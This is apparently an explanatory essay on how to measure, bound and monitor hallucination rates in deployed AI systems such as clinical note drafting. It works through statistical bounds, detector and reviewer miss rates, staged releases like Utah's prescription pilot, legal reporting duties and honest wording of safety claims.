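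The study doesn't report how many of the hallucinations were serious, so the 21.9% is not a rate of major hallucinations. The most common type was an invented detail (73 of 224), followed by answers to questions that the documents could not answer (65). The result shows that a system in real use can hallucinate in around one answer in five. At that rate, a test of 25 answers would almost certainly include at least one hallucination.

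People often discover rarer failures by means other than monitoring. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collected 36 AI and software incidents from court documents, regulators' files and other public sources. In 19 of them (53%), no monitoring alert went off, and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. For example, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip, under a policy that didn't exist. The median time to detection across all 36 incidents was 72 hours. Alerts went off in all four infrastructure failures, such as outages, but in none of the five evaluation failures.

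The 36 incidents are a small and unusual collection. Some didn't involve language models, such as the case of the British Post Office's faulty accounting software, and public incidents tend to be severe. One person decided which incidents were silent. Most importantly, the collection can't include failures that nobody discovered, so the share of all failures that are silent is probably higher than 53%.

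There is also little evidence about which monitoring methods work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine tested it in a live system. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside academic journals and was largely vendors' claims.

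Operators' confidence that they can catch hallucinations is a weak substitute for measuring whether they do. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* describes a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals by Splunk, a software company that sells monitoring tools. In the survey, 85% said it was important to see when a model invents an answer, but only 58% said they could reliably catch it, and the survey did not test whether they could.

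### User reports and delayed harm

Users see every output, so their reports can reveal failures that samples miss and detectors weren't built to find. One report of an invented allergy can lead the company to search its records for similar errors.

User reports are much less useful for measuring a rate. Users have to notice an error before they can report it, and hallucinations are often plausible. The experiment with AI-drafted replies to patients showed that most doctors can overlook the same mistake when they are busy. If users notice one failure in ten and report one in ten of those, the company's 100 daily failures produce one report a day. The number of reports can also double either because the system got worse or because a newspaper wrote about it.

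Two cases from Anthropic show how long a real problem can stay hidden among ordinary complaints. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse from August to early September of that year. Users began to complain in early August, but the company could not tell their reports from the normal variation in feedback until late August, when the reports became more frequent and persistent.

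Something similar happened in spring 2026, when the wordiness instruction was one of three changes that hurt quality. Anthropic started investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems through its own use of the models or its tests. Each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Neither case was specifically about hallucinations, and users would probably find an invented dose harder to notice than a general drop in quality.

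Some harm appears long after the output. If a system wrongly writes in a note that a patient has no allergies, nothing may happen until another doctor prescribes penicillin a year later. By then the statement may have been copied into several other notes, and nobody may connect the reaction with the system. If a new type of failure affects 100 notes a day and takes a month to cause visible harm, about 3,000 notes will be wrong before anyone sees the harm.

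*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) discusses monitoring when the true result arrives late and the operator must rely on substitutes until then. For clinical notes, a count of major hallucinations is a good substitute for a count of injuries, because experts can count the hallucinations on the same day. The company should also follow a random sample of patients for several months, since reviewers may misjudge which errors will cause harm.

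### Zero harm in 323 million interactions

Hippocratic AI sells voice systems that call patients about matters such as appointments, screening and recovery from surgery. In November 2026 its website reported over 323 million patient interactions and "Zero incidents of harm since inception". Taken at face value, this is far stronger evidence than any test in a clinic. If 323 million independent interactions caused no harm, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of harm at about 1 in 108 million.

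That calculation assumes that the company would have found every harmful incident. If its process finds only a share s of them, the corrected bound is 3/(323 million × s). Multiplying by the number of interactions gives the number of harmful incidents that the result leaves possible:

3 / s

The number of incidents compatible with zero discoveries depends on the share the company would have discovered, not on the 323 million interactions. If the company would have discovered every incident, that number is up to about three. If it would have discovered one in 100, the number is up to about 300, and if one in 1,000, up to about 3,000. More interactions lower the possible rate of harm, but they don't make up for monitoring that misses incidents.

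*Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company monitors its calls. Automated raters, trained on clinicians' judgements, score every call. Reviewers also examine transcripts, records of calls passed to a human, incident reports and confirmed safety events. This is more checking than most operators describe, and it could find many kinds of bad advice.

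A transcript shows what the system told a patient, but not what the patient did next or whether bad advice caused harm. Suppose the system reassures someone about a symptom, and two weeks later they go to hospital with a condition that needed earlier treatment. Unless the patient or a doctor reports the connection, the company's records won't show an injury. To find such cases, the company would have to check what happened to patients after their calls.

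The company reports that in a safety study of 306,965 interactions in which clinicians tested the system, the last version gave wrong advice with potential for minor harm in 0.08% of cases. At that rate, a million real conversations would include about 800 cases of such advice. Most might do no harm, but it would be surprising if none did. Mukherjee and colleagues report errors in 0.1% of connected calls for a later version, Polaris 4, and rate all of them as harmless.

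It is also unclear how many of the 323 million interactions could have caused harm. Mukherjee and colleagues, all from Hippocratic AI, report more than 115 million interactions and more than 10 million real patient calls as of an earlier date. If the ratio has stayed the same, 323 million interactions correspond to about 28 million calls. Many calls concern opening hours, parking or scheduling, where a serious medical error is unlikely. In one programme to deliver normal mammogram results, the system tried to reach 11,000 patients, connected with 5,019 and completed 2,734 conversations. A bound on harm should count only conversations in which the system could have given harmful advice.

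None of this shows that the system has harmed anyone, but a smaller study could support the claim much better. If independent clinicians followed 3,000 randomly chosen patients for a month after calls with medical content and found no harm from the advice, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be 0.1%. That sounds much less impressive than zero in 323 million, but readers would know how thoroughly the clinicians had checked for harm.

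### Detecting a failure and preventing it

An audit finds a bad note after the doctor has received it. If the company repairs the cause, the audit protects later patients, but the doctor may already have acted on the note. To prevent that, a detector has to catch the note before it reaches the doctor.

The company could withhold every flagged note and ask the doctor to write it instead. This would stop 90 of the 100 daily failures but also discard about 10,000 good notes, or 1% of the total, which might be acceptable. If experts checked every flagged note before delivery, the good ones could still be used, but at ten minutes each the checks would take about 1,700 hours a day. With only 500 reviews a day, the experts could stop four or five of the 100 failures.

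Blocking answers with current probes can remove many correct ones. Obeso and colleagues let a probe interrupt a model and replace its answer with an admission that it didn't know. The remaining answers were more often correct, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. They consider this impractical for systems that have to be both accurate and helpful.

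Another option is to rewrite flagged text, which both corrected and introduced errors in the cardiology study. A model rewrote each claim that the checker had flagged, and the checker then examined the new version, for up to three rounds. This fully corrected 38 of the 59 distinct hallucinations. But the model also turned 15 distinct correct claims, which the checker had wrongly flagged, into errors. Rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the checker still flagged in the final answers.

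Masimov and colleagues report that genuine errors remained in 1.7% of final answers. This figure excludes errors that the checker accepted. Judging by the internist's review, there were probably several hundred of these among the claims in the first drafts.

When a detector blocks the outputs it flags, the ten failures a day that still get through are the ones it misses, so running it again on the delivered notes won't find them. They make up about 1 in 99,000 delivered notes, so the company would have to audit 500 random notes a day for about 20 months to have a 95% chance of seeing one. To find them sooner, it would need a second detector that catches failures the first one misses.

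## Deciding whether to release and what to claim

Before deciding whether to release a system, somebody has to set a limit on how many major hallucinations would be tolerable. They should do so before the test, because a limit chosen afterwards is likely to be one the system has already met. Under Srivastava's rule in R-BED, a test supports a claim about a rate only if the test's upper bound on that rate is no higher than a threshold fixed in advance.

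### From tolerable harm to a decision

The procedure has four steps:

1. Decide how many uncorrected major hallucinations a year are tolerable, given the harm that one can do.
2. Divide that number by the outputs expected in a year to get a tolerable rate.
3. Compare the tolerable rate with the upper bound from the test, corrected for errors the reviewers miss.
4. Release the system, restrict it, test it further or refuse it.

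Suppose a hospital expects to produce 50,000 clinical notes a month, or 600,000 a year. Its doctors estimate that one in 20 uncorrected major hallucinations would seriously injure a patient, and the hospital will accept one such injury every 20 years. It can therefore tolerate one uncorrected major hallucination a year, or one per 600,000 notes.

Even with perfect reviewers, a clean test of 1,000 notes gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. That rate would mean about 1,800 failures a year, which is 1,800 times the limit. The table shows how many clean notes the hospital would need to show that the system meets this limit or looser ones.

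| Uncorrected failures tolerated per year | Tolerable rate | Clean notes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 600,000 | 1.8 million |
| 12 | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
| 120 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 600 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

The 1.8 million notes in the top row equal three years of production. Having two reviewers spend ten minutes each on every note would take a total of 600,000 hours.

The limit is also only an average. A system that fails once a year on average has a 26% chance of failing at least twice in a given year. If the hospital wants 95% of years to have no more than one failure, the tolerable rate drops to about 1 in 1.7 million.

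The hospital can release the system if the upper bound on its failure rate is within the limit. If the test shows that the rate is above the limit, the hospital should reject the system or have it repaired and tested on new cases. If the test shows neither, R-BED calls the claim "unresolved" and warns against treating that result as safe. Further testing makes sense only if the hospital can do enough to resolve the claim. Another 1,000 notes without a major hallucination would lower the upper bound from 1,800 failures a year to 900.

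Using the system less does not help much either. At a failure rate of 0.3%, the hospital would still see one failure, on average, by the time the system had written 334 notes. Srivastava makes a similar point about releasing a system to 5% of its users, which limits how many people a failure can reach but does not prevent it. Restricting the tasks is more useful, for example by letting the system draft appointment letters but not medication lists. Where the possible harm is severe or irreversible and its prevention is still unproven, R-BED also requires a tested safeguard outside the model. Nobody has yet shown that R-BED leads to better decisions, but this rule makes sense on its own.

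A limit of one failure a year may be stricter than the hospital achieves today. In the experiment by Asgari and colleagues, clinicians who wrote notes themselves hallucinated slightly more than the model did. If the hospital's doctors currently file 500 notes a year with major errors, a system that produced 100 such notes would be an improvement. The hospital could reasonably choose a looser limit in that case, but it would first have to measure its doctors' errors by the same rule as the system's.

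### Adding a doctor's review

The limit applies to uncorrected failures, so the hospital can account for the doctor who reads and signs each note. If the system's failure rate is p and the doctor misses a share m of its major hallucinations, the rate of uncorrected failures is p × m. If p is 0.3%, doctors would have to catch 99.94% of major hallucinations to meet the limit.

Measured results are far from that. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The same proportional reduction would leave the hospital with up to 220 uncorrected failures a year. Hallucinations may also be harder to spot than speech recognition errors, which often make no sense in context. In the experiment with AI-drafted replies to patients, busy physicians missed roughly 65% to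 75% of the errors. At that rate, about 1,200 to 1,350 failures a year would go uncorrected.

The hospital cannot simply use doctors' overall rate of missed errors as m, because the model and the doctor may fail on the same notes. For example, a long file with contradictory entries makes the model more likely to go wrong and also makes its note harder to check.

Two safeguards, such as a detector and a doctor, can also miss the same subtle errors, just as different judge models tend to make the same mistakes.

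When the relationship between two safeguards is unknown, Srivastava uses bounds published by the mathematician Maurice Fréchet in 1951. If the safeguards fail with probabilities a and b, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another fails 20% of the time, the probability that both fail is anywhere from 0 to 10%. Multiplying the two rates gives 2%, but that assumes the failures are independent. For a system that produces 1,800 major hallucinations a year, 2% means 36 uncorrected failures, but there could be as many as 180 if the weaker safeguard fails every time the stronger one does.

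The upper bound also applies to the model and the doctor. If the model produces a major hallucination in 0.3% of notes, and the doctor would overlook one in 10% of notes, both could happen in up to 0.3% of notes, because the doctor might miss every hallucination.

The hospital can narrow this range by planting errors before the detector runs and counting how many get past both the detector and the doctor. R-BED gives credit for human review only if someone has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload and the reviewer can block an output. It also counts how often reviewers reject good outputs, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,800 errors get past both checks, the hospital would have to plant about 5,400 errors and catch them all.

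### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Neither testing nor review is likely to establish a rate of 1 in 600,000, and the hospital may not be able to rule out hallucination by design either. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that any general-purpose language model can hallucinate.

The proof starts with a numbered list of all the models in some very broad class and a numbered list of all possible inputs. It then defines the correct answer to input 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to input 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each input differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, so every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

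The proof is valid, but we can learn little from it about clinical notes. It defines the correct answers so that the models get them wrong, and facts about patients aren't chosen that way. It also allows only one correct answer per input, so "I don't know" usually counts as a hallucination, and it gives no failure rate.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but point out that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. For example, a model that failed on every input longer than a billion words would fail on infinitely many inputs, none of which a hospital would use. They prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired. The proof assumes the training data match real use and the developer knows something about how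 long inputs tend to be. It shows very low rates are possible in principle, but a hospital cannot use it to tell whether a particular system has such a rate.

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech reply differently in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have had no further training. Such a model can't work out a fact like a stranger's birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, by the same logic as the Good-Turing estimate.

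Kalai and colleagues' counterexample is a system with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers. It replies "I don't know" to any question that neither can answer, so it never hallucinates if the database is correct. They blame the persistence of hallucinations partly on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better on average by guessing. They would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and would give one point for a right answer and deduct nine for a wrong one. A guess made with less than 90% confidence then loses points on average. The hospital could similarly penalise an invented allergy more than a blank field in its own tests.

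Saying "I don't know" makes a system less useful, and *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) describes this trade-off mathematically. A system that declines every question never hallucinates but is useless, so what matters is how many questions it is guaranteed to answer correctly. The paper applies a known theorem to show that, in a sufficiently rich formal theory of arithmetic, no program can always reply, answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, and never be wrong on the rest. To avoid errors, it must sometimes decline a question that has a provable answer. This limit does not apply in simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition alone.

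Copying a dose from a patient's record is a simple task in this sense, so these theorems don't rule out a system that never invents a dose. Such a system would need tight limits on what it can write.

### What "zero hallucination" guarantees

Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe a design of this kind, called HALO, in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*. They work for FlowX.AI, which sells AI systems to businesses. HALO answers from approved documents, follows fixed workflows, checks each output against its source, and withholds any that fail. It also logs every step and monitors quality over time.

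Despite their paper's title, Răduță and colleagues describe their aim as containment and acknowledge that some errors will reach users. They estimate the share that will by multiplying the layers' miss rates, which is correct only if the layers miss errors independently. Without that assumption, the Fréchet bound guarantees only that the share is no higher than the best layer's miss rate.

HALO's checks are strongest when the system extracts a specific value from a document. In one example, an invoice total gets 0.30 if it appears exactly in the source, 0.40 if it appears beside the right label, and 0.15 each for a valid format and a plausible size. The correct total, €1,234.56, scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits, the score falls to 0.30 and a person has to review the document. By the same weights, a real amount copied from the wrong line could score 0.60, so whether it passes depends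 on the threshold. If the invoice itself contains the wrong total and the model copies it correctly, it still scores 1.00.

A strict version of this check could guarantee that any value missing from the source is reviewed before it reaches a user. It would have to require an exact match, because a match that allows differences in formatting might also allow a wrong digit. The guarantee would not cover false values that appear in the source, and it would assume that the software works correctly.

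The checks are much weaker on ordinary prose. Răduță and colleagues tested a simplified version on 2,700 responses from older models, with these results:

| Type of response | Hallucinated responses caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Text based on structured records | 95% | 65% |
| Answers to questions | 91% | 21% |
| Summaries | 48% | 27% |

Clinical notes are most like the summaries, and the source checks missed more than half of the summaries that contained hallucinations. Across all response types, withholding the lowest-scoring half reduced the share of responses with hallucinations from 35% to 24%. A judge model did considerably better than the source checks, but averaging the two scores was slightly worse than using the judge alone. Răduță and colleagues have not tested all six layers together.

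Mathematical proof has a similar limit, because a valid proof can still give the user a wrong answer if the question was mistranslated into formal language. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026), which proposes answers backed by machine-checked proofs, distinguishes these translation mistakes from unsupported answers.

If ordinary software, instead of the model, copies the medication list from the record, the hospital can guarantee that the model hasn't invented a dose in that list. The model could still invent one elsewhere in the note, so the hospital has to rely on testing and review for the text the model writes.

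### Releasing in stages

A staged release lets a hospital collect evidence from real use while limiting the harm a failure can do. Utah is trying this with Doctronic's AI system for renewing prescriptions. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived those requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

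The pilot limits the tasks as well as the number of patients. The system can renew existing prescriptions but not start new ones. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists about 190 eligible drugs and excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, describes a first phase in which physicians review renewals for 250 patients before they go to the pharmacy, and a second in which physicians review renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they go. A clean first phase would give an upper bound of 1.2%. A clean second phase would lower the bound to 0.3% and show how the system performs when nobody checks renewals beforehand. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, instead describes review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by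 a random sample of about 10%. This would be more informative, because thousands of blood pressure renewals could not mask a problem with blood thinners.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. Without their review, about 6.5% of all requests (9% × 72%) would have led to a renewal that a physician was not yet ready to approve. The first phase was therefore not a clean test, although those renewals were not necessarily dangerous.

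After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Physicians had to authorise every renewal during that time, so the lack of reports is little evidence of how safe the system would be without that check.

The pilot has also led to tighter limits. In its May memo, the state office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and asking patients about signs of bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners. In April, the state's medical licensing board had asked for the whole programme to be suspended. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October, Utah had expanded its experiment to pilots with other companies.

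The hospital with 600,000 notes a year could plan its own release in three stages.

| Stage | Notes that experts check | Upper bound if clean | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run, with no notes used for care | 1,000 | 0.30% | 1,800 |
| One clinic, with every note checked before filing | 3,000 | 0.10% | 600 |
| Whole hospital, with a random audit of 1,000 filed notes a month for a year | 12,000 | 0.025% | 150 |

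Each result helps the hospital plan the next stage. At a rate of 0.3%, for example, the 3,000 notes in the clinic would include about nine major hallucinations, which the experts could catch before filing. The last stage counts the failures that remain after the doctors' review, which is what the hospital most wants to know. But even a year with no failures found would not rule out 150 times as many as the hospital tolerates.

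The audit is much better at showing that the system exceeds the limit than at showing that it doesn't. If the rate of uncorrected failures were 1 in 600,000, the chance of finding any among 12,000 notes would be 2%. The hospital should therefore pause the system as soon as the audit confirms one uncorrected failure. It should also pause if doctors start missing more planted errors than the plan allows, or if the supplier changes the model without notice. Srivastava suggests that every approval should expire, after 90 days at most for the riskiest systems. The hospital should write these conditions down before release and name someone with the authority to act on them.

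Some ways of staging a release cannot reliably detect rare failures. Răduță and colleagues recommend sending about 10% of the traffic to a new version and returning automatically to the old one if quality falls. For this hospital, 10% is 5,000 notes a month. If the new version failed once in 10,000 notes, 60 times the tolerable rate, the chance of seeing no failures in a month would be 61%.

### Legal duties after release

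Medical device laws require manufacturers to keep monitoring a product after release, but they apply only to software that counts as a medical device. Whether software counts depends largely on what the manufacturer intends it to do, so a tool that suggests treatments is more likely to qualify than one that only drafts notes.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on their devices for as long as the devices are in use. As adopted, it gives them up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died or their health has unexpectedly and seriously deteriorated, and 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health. The AI Act of 2024 also requires high-risk AI systems to be monitored. The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in late 2025, including a delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk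 systems, so manufacturers need to check which version is in force.

In the United States, FDA rules generally give manufacturers 30 days to report that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again, which could include a major hallucination that a doctor caught in time. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. In February 2026, the FDA aligned its quality rules with ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to gather feedback from use.

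None of these laws sets a maximum hallucination rate or specifies how many outputs to audit. The reporting deadlines start only when somebody learns of a problem, so a hallucination that nobody notices goes unreported. A hospital that wants random audits should therefore put them in its contract with the supplier.

### Wording the claim

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General investigated and announced in September 2024 that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, according to Healthcare Dive. The settlement requires Pieces to explain clearly what its figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to *The Eyes of Texas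 are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye.

Supporting a claim that the severe error rate is below 1 in 100,000 by testing alone would take about 300,000 outputs with no severe errors found, and more if the reviewers missed any. Readers also need to know how the company defined "severe" and when it counted errors. It could report a very low rate by defining the word narrowly, or by counting only errors that remained after its own staff had corrected the summaries.

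"Our system does not hallucinate" is a poor claim because no test can support it. After a clean test of 1,000 notes, the hospital's supplier could instead make a claim like this invented example:

> In November 2026, we tested version 3.2 on 1,000 consultations drawn at random from one hospital's adult outpatient clinics in September. Two doctors compared each note with the recording and the patient's record, and found no false or unsupported statements that could change an important decision or cause serious harm if left uncorrected. They caught 140 of 200 similar errors we had planted. Allowing for errors they may have missed, we estimate with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.6% of notes contain such a statement. The test did not cover children, scanned records or later versions.

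This is longer and less impressive, but a buyer can use it. A hospital with 600,000 notes a year can work out that up to 3,600 of them might contain a major hallucination before a doctor reviews them. A children's hospital can see that the test did not include children. If the supplier is now selling version 3.3, the buyer knows to ask for a new test.
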